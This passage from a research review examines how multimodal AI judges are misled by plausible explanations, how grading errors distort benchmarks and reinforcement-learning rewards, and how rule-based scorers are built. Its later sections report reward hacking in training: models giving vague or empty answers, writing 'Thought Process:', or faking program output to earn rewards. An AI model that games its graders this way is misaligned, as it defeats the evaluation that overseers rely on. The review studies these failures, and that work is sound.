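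Judges also reversed firm verdicts. Of the wrong answers that a judge called "definitely incorrect" when it saw no explanation, it accepted 36% to 39% after seeing an explanation that supported them. It accepted only 10% after seeing generic text, so changes between runs can't account for most of the reversals. Open models were more susceptible, with their rejection of wrong answers falling by about 20 points on average, compared with 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary judges. The other two proprietary judges went against the trend.

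On average, the judges answered only 52% of these questions correctly, so the researchers added 70 easy ones and had GPT-5.4 mini write deliberately wrong answers to them. The judges could solve 93% of the easy questions themselves. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when no explanation was given and about 77% when there was a persuasive one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved every easy question, yet its rejection rate still fell by 6 points. This is an example of the second cause, because the judge could get the answer from the image but the text still swayed its verdict. The average fall was about half as large as on the main questions, so being able to solve a problem seems to make a judge less easily swayed by the text.

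### A lower bar for acceptance

An explanation could make a judge worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or more likely to accept any answer. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates these two effects. In this model, the judge gives each answer an internal score for how correct it seems and accepts the answer if the score is above a threshold. Correct answers score higher on average, but some incorrect answers score higher than some correct ones.

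Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The decision criterion, c, is the height of the bar relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means that the judge leans towards accepting. If W is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and C is the share of correct answers that it rejects, then:

d′ = z(W) − z(C)

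c = ½ × [z(W) + z(C)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1. Here is the calculation for Gemma 3-12B, an open model from Google:

| | No explanation | Plain justification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 45 of 96 (46.9%) | 21 of 96 (21.9%) |
| Correct answers rejected | 24 of 84 (28.6%) | 9 of 84 (10.7%) |
| z(W) | −0.078 | −0.776 |
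| z(C) | −0.565 | −1.243 |
| d′ | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| c | −0.32 | −1.01 |

Gemma's discriminability barely changed, while its bar for accepting an answer fell by 0.69 standard deviations. Worse perception would have produced a different pattern. If Gemma had kept its bar at −0.32 and lost all ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, it would have rejected 37% of both, and its rejection rate for correct answers would have risen. Instead, both rejection rates fell, as they do when a judge lowers its bar.

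The averages over all 14 judges show the same pattern. The criterion fell by 0.39 with plain justifications, 0.45 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.39 with persuasion. Discriminability (d′) rose by 0.04 to 0.09, which is too little to distinguish from no change. For plain justifications, the 95% interval for the change in d′ runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so a modest change in either direction is possible. Individual judges also varied, with d′ falling by 0.28 for Gemini 3 Flash. The method assumes that the internal marks of both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, and two rejection rates aren't enough to test that.

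Judges can accept answers more readily and still use the image. Without an explanation, 11 judges rejected wrong answers 17 points more often than correct ones. Replacing the picture with a blank image reduced that difference to 6 points, so the picture was helping them, though not very much. With a blank image and a plain justification, they still accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

### Irrelevant explanations and two exceptions

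Judges became more lenient only when the explanation supported the particular answer. Generic text raised the criterion slightly, by 0.08, so longer responses alone don't account for the leniency. Mismatched reasoning raised the average criterion by 0.95 and made all 14 judges stricter.

Judges also rejected 54% of the correct answers when irrelevant reasoning came with them, even though the prompt asked only whether the final answer was correct. A nonsensical explanation might make a careful person suspicious too, but they would check the answer against the image.

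Two judges did not become more lenient when an explanation supported the wrong answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and between 63.5% and 67.7% with a supporting one. Generic text made it stricter by about the same amount, so the content of the explanation seems to have had little influence. The researchers ran every judge at its lowest available reasoning setting, but this model's still allowed some thinking, which may have contributed to its resistance.

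GPT-5.6 Luna improved with a plain justification, rejecting 38.5% of the wrong answers instead of 28.1%, and 16.7% of the correct ones instead of 22.6%. Its discriminability rose by 0.50, but generic text also raised it by 0.29, so the improvement didn't depend entirely on useful content.

Luna was less resistant on a second set of questions, which ask judges to identify objects in everyday scenes. Its rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 75.0% to 70.8% when the answers came with a plain justification, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only from 92.5% to 90.8%. Across 12 judges, the average rate fell from 73.0% to 57.5%. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the answer named, the average fell further, to 50.3%, even though the box showed the judges where to look.

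### Removing or swapping the evidence

A more drastic test removes what the judge needs to reach a verdict. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had 26 models score answers from 1 to 10 on 1,804 examples based on 29 existing datasets, then changed the inputs and asked for a new score. In some tests they replaced the image with a black one, deleted the question, or did both. In others they substituted an image or question from an unrelated example. A sound judge should lower its score sharply in every case.

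Bias-Deviation measures whether it does. If y is the original score and ŷ is the score after the change:

Bias-Deviation = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) ÷ (y − 1)

The result is the drop in score divided by the largest possible drop. It is 1 if the judge's score drops from 9 to 1, and 0 if the score stays at 9. The average excludes answers that scored 1 at first, since their score can't drop.

Bias-Conformity measures whether the judge's score stays steady after a change that shouldn't affect it, such as a slight alteration to the picture or a caption that repeats what the image already shows.

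Bias-Conformity = average of 1 − |y − ŷ| ÷ max(y − 1, 10 − y)

Here a judge that stays at 9 gets 1, and one that goes from 9 to 7 gets 0.75. High values are better on both measures. The following table shows Bias-Deviation for five judges and the average of all the results:

| Judge | Image removed | Question removed | Both removed | Image swapped | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
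| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

With the image missing, Gemini 3 Pro's Bias-Deviation of 0.91 would lower an original score of 9 to 1.7, close to the largest drop the scale allows, while GPT-4.1 mini's 0.05 would lower it only to 8.6. General ability doesn't explain the difference. GPT-5.1, at its high reasoning setting, deducted only a fifth of the available points even when both the image and the question were missing.

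Swapping the question or the image gives the clearest evidence that judges favour text. Nearly every judge detected a mismatched question, which it could do by reading alone. When the image was mismatched, scores fell only about half as much on average, even though the new image was random and unrelated to the answer. The missing-question test is harder to interpret because a judge can often infer the question from the answer. This may be why even Gemini 3 Pro lowered its scores so little.

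A black image may be impossible to grade, so a judge forced to score one might give an arbitrary number. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with three judges and let them decline to score. The judges declined in only 6.5% to 26.1% of cases. With those cases left out, their overall results were slightly worse. GPT-5 mini, for example, fell from 0.612 to 0.595. Some drop is expected, because the excluded cases are those in which the judge recognised the problem.

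Most judges did well on Bias-Conformity, with averages between 0.84 and 0.91 for the four kinds of harmless change. A high value can be misleading by itself, because a judge that barely uses the image will also be steady when the image changes slightly. LLaVA-Critic-72B, a model trained for judging, was among the steadiest, at 0.93 to 0.97, but it also lowered its score very little when the image was missing.

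### Changing the prompt

When only the final answer matters, the simplest fix is to hide the explanation from the judge. In JUPE, this raises the share of wrong answers the judge rejects from about 30% to 42%. The judge for BabyVision's text questions doesn't have to read the image either, because it compares the answer with a reference. Neither option works when the judge must also grade the explanation.

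For those cases, *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* tested five sentences, each added to the prompt on its own, with ten judges that were shown persuasive explanations. Without explanations, these judges rejected 40.2% of the wrong answers and 22.5% of the correct ones. The persuasive explanations made them reject fewer wrong answers, and the last column of the table shows how much of that drop each sentence reversed.

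| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 11.3 | – |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4 | 14.3 | 38% |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5 | 13.3 | 20% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3 | 11.7 | 6% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2 | 11.2 | 5% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2 | 11.8 | −1% |

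Warning the judge about the explanation had almost no effect. Asking it to be conservative worked best on average, but two small Gemma models accounted for about three-quarters of the gain, and the other eight judges improved by only 2 points on average. The request also makes judges stricter without improving their perception of the image. Gemma 3-12B rejected 48.5% of wrong answers, up from 25.8%, but it also rejected 24.8% of correct answers, up from 9.8%. This returned it roughly to its performance without explanations.

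Having the judge solve the problem first is more promising in principle, because the judge has to use the image before the explanation can influence its answer. The JUPE prompt was a weak test of this approach because judges had to reply with a single letter and ran at the lowest reasoning setting, leaving them little or no room to work out an answer.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* includes a fuller version, in which the judge writes its own answer and then compares both candidates with it. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 31.8% on pairs where the more informative answer was worse. On the other pairs it fell from 85.3% to 80.7%, because the judge penalised correct details that its own answer didn't mention. GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose by about 1.6 points.

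BIRCH, a method from the same paper, worked better. The judge first corrects both candidate answers against the image and merges them into one text, then compares each candidate with that text. Since the merged text covers the details in both answers, the judge no longer penalises correct additions. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose to 75.8%, and its accuracy on the misleading pairs rose to 45.3%. The gain is large for about twice the computing time, but GPT-4o still did worse than chance on those pairs. The judge may fail to correct an appealing falsehood in the first step, or it may write a sound correction and still prefer the more informative answer.

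Asking a judge to reason before its verdict doesn't reliably fix the problem either. Six open judges in JUPE were tested this way on the four-label scale, which the researchers converted to a range from 0 to 100. With reasoning, a plain justification raised the average rating of wrong answers by 11.5 points, compared with 14.1 without it. But reasoning also raised the ratings of wrong answers that had no explanation, so wrong answers with a plain justification ended up with a higher average rating, at 73 instead of 70.

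Lee and colleagues tested prompts that require the judge to inspect the question, image and response separately before combining its findings. An ideal judge would average 1 across their nine tests. With these prompts, Qwen3-VL-8B's average rose from 0.660 to 0.726, closing about a fifth of the gap to 1. GPT-5 mini's rose from 0.612 to 0.645, closing less than a tenth of the gap, and LLaVA-Critic-7B's barely changed. A shorter instruction to check all three inputs made LLaVA-Critic-7B worse.

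### Training the judge

Training can improve a judge more than a prompt can, at least on the kind of error it targets. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* builds a training set of about 3,000 questions, each with three answers: one that is correct, one with a wrong visual detail but sound reasoning, and one with errors in both. During reinforcement learning, the judge ranks the answers and earns a reward of 1 for putting them in that order, two-thirds or one-third for a partly right order, and 0 for the exact reverse. No person has to label the answers, because the correct order follows from how they were made.

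After training, Flex-Judge made mistakes on 14.3% of the pairs with a wrong visual detail, down from 23.5%. Misperception fell by over a quarter, from 9.4% to 6.7%, and failure to use a correct perception fell by nearly half, from 14.1% to 7.6%. The smaller drop in misperception makes sense, since learning to check an answer against the image doesn't necessarily improve the judge's perception.

However, these test pairs resemble the training material, and agreement with human raters improved less. When choosing between two answers, with ties excluded, Flex-Judge agreed with humans 64.5% of the time, up from 62.3%. The correlation between its scores for single answers and human scores rose from 0.404 to 0.466.

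Much of this improvement may not depend on the altered visual details. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained Flex-Judge on 10,000 examples of ordinary preference data, which pair a better answer with a worse one, and the correlation rose to 0.454. The same amount of the new data raised it to 0.458 with the same kind of pairwise reward and to 0.476 with the three-way ranking reward. The comparison covers general agreement with human raters, so ordinary data might still do much less than the new data to reduce perceptual mistakes.

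Training a model as a judge doesn't ensure that it uses the image. In tests by Lee and colleagues, four models trained for judging had average scores between 0.54 and 0.65, compared with 0.87 for Gemini 3 Pro. The 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-Critic did slightly worse than the 7-billion-parameter version.

Another approach is to train one judge on many tasks, in the hope that it will learn to judge and not just memorise a prompt format. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-30B on six yes-or-no tasks, which cover whether an image matches a text, is safe, and looks natural, plausible and technically sound. The judge writes out its reasoning and earns a reward for a correct verdict in the required format. They measured its performance with Macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights the "yes" and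 "no" classes equally.

The score rose on all six tasks, by 3.7 to 18.1 points, and the average rose from 67.3 to 79.7. But reinforcement learning had no clear advantage over simpler training on these tasks, since a judge that learned the same six by imitating the correct verdicts averaged 79.9. Separate reinforcement-learning judges for each task also averaged 79.9, so mixing the tasks didn't raise the average, though it does allow one model to replace six.

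Reinforcement learning made a clear difference when the judges had to choose the better of two images, a format they hadn't seen in training. The combined judge's safety score rose from 73.1 to 82.2, while the score of the judge trained by imitation fell to 49.4.

None of these tasks pairs an image with a plausible but false explanation, so they don't directly test whether the judge would still follow the text. The closest tasks check whether an image matches a text. The score rose by 3.7 and 9.9 points on the two training tasks of this kind, but by only 1.2 points, from 59.4 to 60.6, in the unfamiliar two-image format.

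## How grading errors distort benchmark scores and training

The second premise in the case against judges is that their mistakes distort benchmark scores and training. For benchmarks, basic algebra shows when this happens. A model's reported score depends on three quantities:

- **p** is the model's true accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct.
- **t** is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The false rejection rate is 1 − t.
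- **f** is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, which is the false acceptance rate.

The reported score, q, adds the accepted correct answers to the accepted wrong ones:

q = tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p

When a judge accepts a fraction f of wrong answers and a fraction t of correct ones, a model that gets everything wrong still scores f, and each point of true accuracy adds only t − f points to the score. If t and f are the same for every model and t is larger than f, the judge ranks the models correctly but overrates weak ones and underrates strong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. The two kinds of error cancel at a true accuracy of 75%, so the judge overrates every model below that level and underrates every model above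 it.

The judge also makes models look more alike than they are. In JUPE, the benchmark that varies the explanation attached to an answer, adding step-by-step reasoning led the average judge to accept 88.3% of correct answers and 71.4% of wrong ones. If one model were right 30% of the time and another 50%, these rates would give them scores of about 76% and 80%. The 20-point lead would shrink to 3.4 points, which is within the margin of error for a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

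### How a ranking can reverse

A judge's rates can also differ from model to model. JUPE's judges accepted more answers of both kinds when an explanation supported them, so they would favour a model that explains itself. This table applies JUPE's average rates to two imaginary models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | step-by-step reasoning | none |
| True accuracy (p) | 30% | 50% |
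| Correct answers accepted (t) | 88.3% | 76.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted (f) | 71.4% | 57.6% |
| Reported score (q) | 76% | 67% |

Model A comes out nine points ahead although it is right much less often.

The example assumes that JUPE's rates would hold for both models. JUPE measured those rates on answers from a single model, GPT-5.4 mini, and the judges had no reference answer. A model that is right only 30% of the time might make cruder mistakes, which a judge would reject more often. The averages also hide large differences between judges. With each judge's own rates from *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, 12 of the 14 judges would put Model A ahead, though GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash would do so by only about one point. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which explanations hardly affect, would correctly rank Model B first, with 65% to Model A's 52%.

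Differences in the models' ability can have a similar effect, because stronger models tend to make more convincing mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors in reinforcement learning. In one of them, the share of wrong answers caught by a grader without a reference fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. Missing more of a strong model's mistakes would exaggerate its lead instead of reversing it.

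### Correcting the score

If t and f are known, rearranging the formula gives the true accuracy:

p = (q − f) ÷ (t − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also produce both kinds of error. To apply it to a judge, researchers estimate t and f from a calibration set of answers that both people and the judge have graded. Dividing by t − f magnifies any error in those estimates, so a weak judge, for which t − f is small, needs a much larger calibration set.

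The next table uses a variance formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues to show how much larger. It assumes a model with a true accuracy of 30%, a very large benchmark, and a calibration set with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. The last column gives the number of answers people would have to grade to estimate the model's accuracy to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence.

| Judge | t | f | t − f | Answers to grade |
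|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision-Gen's judge | 89.3% | 1.5% | 0.88 | about 60 |
| The example with 30% and 10% errors | 90% | 30% | 0.60 | about 950 |
| JUPE average, step-by-step reasoning | 88.3% | 71.4% | 0.17 | about 12,000 |

Without a judge, people could reach the same precision by grading about 320 of the model's own answers. A judge as good as BabyVision-Gen's therefore saves a lot of work. With a judge like JUPE's average, the correction takes far more human grading than the judge replaces. The middle judge would save work only if researchers could reuse the calibration set for several models.

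Fiedler (2026) studies this practice in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. A shared correction subtracts the same f from both models' scores and divides by the same t − f, so it enlarges the gap between the models but cannot reverse it. If the judge's scores rank the models wrongly, the corrected scores will too. In the example above, correcting Model A's score with the rates for answers without explanations would give it an accuracy of 99%.

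Fiedler found such a failure with real judges on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a text-only exam. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the lead that each method estimated for Gemma, in percentage points, with two different judges:

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
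| Correction with shared t and f | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with each model's own t and f | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw scores and the shared correction wrongly put Qwen ahead, with 95% intervals that excluded a tie. Both judges graded Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's. Mistral Large, for example, had a t − f of 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Separate corrections avoided this confident mistake, but their intervals were more than 90 points wide. PPI++ starts from human grades for a sample of the model's answers and uses the judge only to adjust them, giving the judge less weight if it is inaccurate. It correctly put Gemma ahead but made its lead about three times too large.

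Fiedler recommends estimating t − f separately for each model before trusting a comparison. This check can reveal a problem, but a comparison that passes it can still be wrong. On the mathematics questions, the two models were almost exactly tied and the judges' t − f didn't differ clearly between them, yet the raw scores and the shared correction both showed a lead for Qwen.

### Random errors in rewards

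In training, what matters is each rollout's reward relative to its group's average. Suppose first that the judge's errors depend only on whether a rollout is correct. A correct rollout then earns t on average and a wrong one earns f. Subtracting the group average, q, gives:

correct rollout: t − q = (t − f)(1 − p)

wrong rollout: f − q = −(t − f)p

A perfect grader would give 1 − p and −p. The judge's errors therefore multiply the expected signal by t − f, which would leave 17% of it at JUPE's rates for step-by-step reasoning.

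The usual group-based methods also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the resulting difference between the average advantages of correct and wrong rollouts:

(t − f) ÷ √(q(1 − q))

With a perfect grader, this difference is 1 ÷ √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the correlation between reward and correctness:

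correlation = (t − f) × √(p(1 − p)) ÷ √(q(1 − q))

For Model A, which is right 30% of the time, this is 0.169 × 0.458 ÷ 0.424, or about 0.18. The judge would separate correct and wrong rollouts by 0.40 standard deviations on average, compared with 2.18 for a perfect grader.

The correction for benchmark scores can't restore this signal. It subtracts one constant from every reward and divides by another, which leaves the advantages unchanged because training standardises the rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that this is why methods for correcting noisy rewards have to act after the standardisation.

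In theory, a weak signal only slows training. Rad and colleagues model training as competition between correct and wrong kinds of answer. If t is larger than f, the wrong kinds eventually disappear, however small the difference. If t equals f, the model does not systematically improve, and if t is smaller than f, training makes it worse. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs with artificial grading errors and found that learning reversed when t was about equal to f.

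The prediction that noisy training reaches the same final accuracy assumes unlimited training and no penalty for moving away from the original model. Real training runs are limited and often include such a penalty. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the same experiments, accuracy was 20.8% when the grading had no errors. When t − f was 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% if most grading errors were false rejections and 14.6% if most were false acceptances.

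False acceptances were also more harmful in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), which added grading errors while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 48.4 to 47.8 with 10% false rejections and to 46.8 with 10% false acceptances. The correlation formula suggests one reason. If a model is right 30% of the time and t − f is 0.3, the correlation between reward and correctness is 0.48 when all the errors are false rejections and 0.34 when all are false acceptances. False acceptances do more damage on hard problems because the judge has more wrong rollouts to accept, while false rejections do more damage on easy problems, where most rollouts are correct. JUPE's judges mostly made false acceptances, so they would be least useful on hard problems.

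Some models can learn despite a surprising amount of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, so t − f was only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30% of the rewards.

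Despite these results, a judge with a t − f of 0.2 may not be good enough, because real judges don't err at random. In another study in the same review, training with judges that were up to 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. An 81% accurate judge is far more accurate than rewards that are wrong for 40% of questions, although the comparison is loose because the set-ups differ.

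Grading errors can also be correlated among answers to the same problem. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) studied 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems, graded by rule-based programs, and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight answers with that correlation carry as much information as 8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7, independent ones. Sampling more answers to the same problem therefore averages out less error than it would if the errors were independent. Part of the correlation may arise because some problems are harder than others.

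### Systematic errors and reward exploitation

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of grading error. The probability of a random error depends only on whether the output is correct, while the probability of a systematic error also depends on something else about the problem or the output, such as its wording. Averaging over many rollouts reduces random error, and a model can't learn to cause it. But if a feature of the output triggers a systematic error, training can make that feature more common.

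Most of the variation in a judge's score between runs is random in this sense. A deterministic scorer always gives the same output the same score, so any mistakes it makes are systematic. Whether these mistakes matter in training depends on whether the model can learn to produce the outputs that trigger them.

At JUPE's rates, a model that is right 30% of the time would earn an average reward of 0.63 without explanations and 0.76 with step-by-step reasoning, a gain of 0.13 with no improvement in accuracy. If the model already explained its answers, going from none correct to all correct would raise its average reward by only 0.17. Training would therefore strongly favour explanations that support the answer, whether or not the answer is right, which would be reward exploitation.

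The incentive would fade once every rollout included such an explanation, because including one would no longer give a rollout an advantage. But training could then favour the kinds of explanation that raise the judge's scores most. JUPE didn't train any models, so this is a prediction from its rates.

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic grading errors by training two small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task that a program can grade perfectly, and building specific mistakes into the grader. With a perfect grader, one of the models reached 85.6%.

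| Grader's mistake | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random false acceptances or false rejections | Slower, usually with a similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Slower |
| Accepts numbers close to the correct one | Accuracy stops rising early |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | Accuracy stops at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | Accuracy falls to 0.6% |

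The models learned to avoid the false rejections. When the grader rejected English, for example, Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic. False acceptances let the models earn rewards without learning the arithmetic. When the grader accepted nearby numbers, almost every rollout earned the full reward by about step 50, so there was little left to learn from.

The two trigger words had different effects because they accompanied different behaviour. A model could put "Certainly" at the start of a sound solution, but to include "python", it wrote something that looked like a program and made up the output instead of doing the arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how common the triggering behaviour was initially and whether outputs with that behaviour were more or less accurate than average.

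The grader's initial error rate did not reliably predict how well the trained models would perform. When the researchers halved the range of accepted numbers to include only those above or only those below the correct answer, the grader made fewer mistakes at first. But the models ended up worse, probably because the one-sided rule pushed them towards overestimating or underestimating. Using a perfect grader for one training step in ten largely fixed the runs that had stopped improving, while fixing the runs that collapsed required using it for one step in two.

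Even a narrow numerical tolerance, which a scorer may need to allow for small differences in colour or position, can admit clear mistakes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested four rule-based mathematics graders on correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms and on correct answers altered to make them wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that one grader accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. The graders also systematically rejected some correct answers, with acceptance rates on the rewritten versions ranging from 53.8% to 95.2%.

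Models do not learn to exploit every systematic grading error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined automated tests that accepted some faulty programs. Training did not increase the share of false acceptances in any of the three model families. Still, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a few tasks that the researchers could identify in advance.

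Judges can also reinforce errors by overlooking them. Khan and colleagues, whose FOCUS benchmark plants errors in good outputs, warn that a reward may fail to penalise errors that the judge misses. If a flawed picture and a sound one receive the same reward, training does not steer the model towards the sound one. This may be why grey backgrounds appeared when Xu and colleagues trained a video generator with a judge.

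### Exploitation in multimodal training

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a technical report on two open multimodal models, gives the most direct examples of grading errors distorting multimodal training. In pilot runs, some judges rewarded answers that were too vague to be wrong, and the model learned to give them. After more than 500 training iterations, it answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10". Asked for a speed in a relativity problem, it answered "a velocity very close to the speed of light". A judge that only checks whether an answer conflicts with the reference could accept both.

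The report also shows how a weak grader for one kind of problem can affect training on others. The developers trained one model on many kinds of problem at once. They had refined the grader for science and mathematics, but not the graders for general questions about one or several images. On the single-image questions, the model changed its outputs in ways that raised its reward without improving accuracy. On the multi-image questions, it found shortcuts that the grader repeatedly rewarded by mistake. After step 150, the reward for science and mathematics stopped rising, even though its grader was sound, and scores on three related benchmarks, including MathVista, fell sharply.

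The developers blame the multi-image grader for the collapse and conclude that a weak grader in any domain can ruin the whole run. This explanation is plausible because all the problems train the same model, so updates that reinforce a shortcut on one kind of problem can damage performance on another. But the run in the report had two weak graders, and it is unclear how much each contributed. It is also a single case, so it shows that such a collapse can happen but not how often.

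To address grading errors, the developers wrote separate rules for each domain. The model has to mark its final answer, and the grader compares only the marked part with the reference. For many tasks, a program first looks for an exact match or a number within a set tolerance, and a judge decides only if the program finds neither. The rules differ because a difference that matters in one task may not matter in another. For example, "43" and "43.0" are equal in a mathematics problem but not when the task is to copy text from an image. The developers also recommend testing each grader on the kinds of answer the model produces.

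Models that judge text have failed more severely. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, 94% of a model's outputs came to contain only "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as correct. In another, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training image generators with rewards for attractiveness or human preference and with rewards for matching the prompt. With every type, the generators learned to exploit the reward by producing images that scored highly despite unrealistic artifacts. Adding a second reward that penalised artifacts reduced the problem.

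A stronger judge may be harder to exploit. *RewardDance* (2025) asks a multimodal model whether a generated image is better than a reference image, and uses the probability that it answers yes as the reward. With large judges, the rewards varied widely throughout training, which *RewardDance* takes as proof that the generator wasn't exploiting the judges. Varied rewards suggest that the generator hadn't settled on one type of high-scoring image, but they don't show that the images with the highest rewards were the best.

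Rewards that check a fact can have side effects too. In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), training an image generator on a preference score tended to reduce image quality. Training it on a text-recognition reward, which checks whether the requested words appear in the picture, made the pictures slightly less attractive. That matters for a poster, but much less for a maze or a chart, which can be correct without looking good.

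## How deterministic task-specific scorers are built

To grade a video of a maze, a scorer needs the correct route, the route shown in the video and a rule for how much each mistake costs. A complete scoring system for visual puzzles has six parts:

- **Generator.** A program that creates problems by choosing details at random, such as the size of a maze and the position of its walls.
- **Solver.** A program that computes the correct solution to each problem.
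- **Task metadata.** A stored record of the problem and its solution.
- **Extraction.** The step that finds the answer in the model's output. In a maze video, this means locating the agent, the dot that moves through the maze, in every frame.
- **Checks.** Tests of the extracted answer, such as whether the agent entered a wall.
- **Combination rule.** A formula that turns the results of the checks into one score.

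The generator, solver and metadata provide a dependable reference answer. Fair grading then depends on the other three parts, which are simple for text answers and much harder for images and video.

### Matching text answers

*Vero* (2026), an open method for training multimodal models with reinforcement learning, has ten rules for grading answers. Each training question has an answer type, which determines the rule. For most short answers, the model must put its final answer in a marked box, so extraction only means finding the box. Here are three of the rules, with questions from Vero's training data:

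| Rule | Question | Correct answer | Example of grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | What kind of bird is this? | Seagull | "Seagull" passes, "gull" fails |
| Number | What is the size of the angle? | 126 | "126.0" passes, and so does "126.4" if the rule allows an error of 0.5 |
| Box overlap | Where are the surveillance cameras? | Coordinates of a box around each camera | A box passes if it overlaps the true one enough |

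Exact match is the strictest of these. Designers can list several accepted answers to avoid rejecting "gull", and Vero has a separate rule for such lists. A numerical rule is more flexible because it compares values instead of characters. It can treat "40,000" and "40000.0" as equal, but it will accept "40 thousand" only if it parses number words.

For boxes, the usual measure is intersection over union:

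overlap = area that both boxes share ÷ total area that the two boxes cover

In the example from Vero, the box around one camera is 20 units wide and 20 high, in an image scaled to 1,000 by 1,000. If a model draws a box of the right size but 5 units too far to the right, the two boxes share 300 square units and together cover 500. The overlap is therefore 0.6, which passes Vero's threshold of 0.5. If the box is also 5 units too low, the overlap drops to 0.39 and it fails. The same diagonal error on a box 200 units on each side would leave an overlap of 0.91, so the rule is much stricter about small objects. When an image contains several objects, the program finds the best pairing of predicted and true boxes and penalises missing and extra ones.

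Vero's reward gives 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.2 for the right format, so a wrong answer in the right format still scores 0.2. Open-ended answers, such as captions, go to Qwen3-32B, a text-only judge that can't check a caption against the picture.

The rules work partly because Vero selects questions that suit them. It uses a language model to remove units and currency signs from the reference answers. Outside the captioning tasks, it drops questions with several answers or with answers that a program would have to interpret. It also excludes datasets of yes-or-no questions, which a model can often get right by guessing.

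### Generating problems with known solutions

Grading a generated video by rules requires puzzles whose solutions a program can compute and recognise, because the video has no separate final answer to check. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents VBVR, a collection of 150 such tasks, with scorers for 100 of them. Each task is a type of puzzle with a generator that can produce thousands of examples.

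In one task, an agent has to cross a grid without entering cells marked with an X. The generator chooses a grid between 5 and 10 cells wide, places 3 to 15 obstacles, and picks a start and a goal. Wang and colleagues estimate that this gives more than a billion different problems. Before saving a problem, the generator searches for a route to check that the puzzle can be solved. It also rejects images in which objects overlap too much or text is too small to read. It then saves the opening image, the written instruction, the correct final image and a video of the solution.

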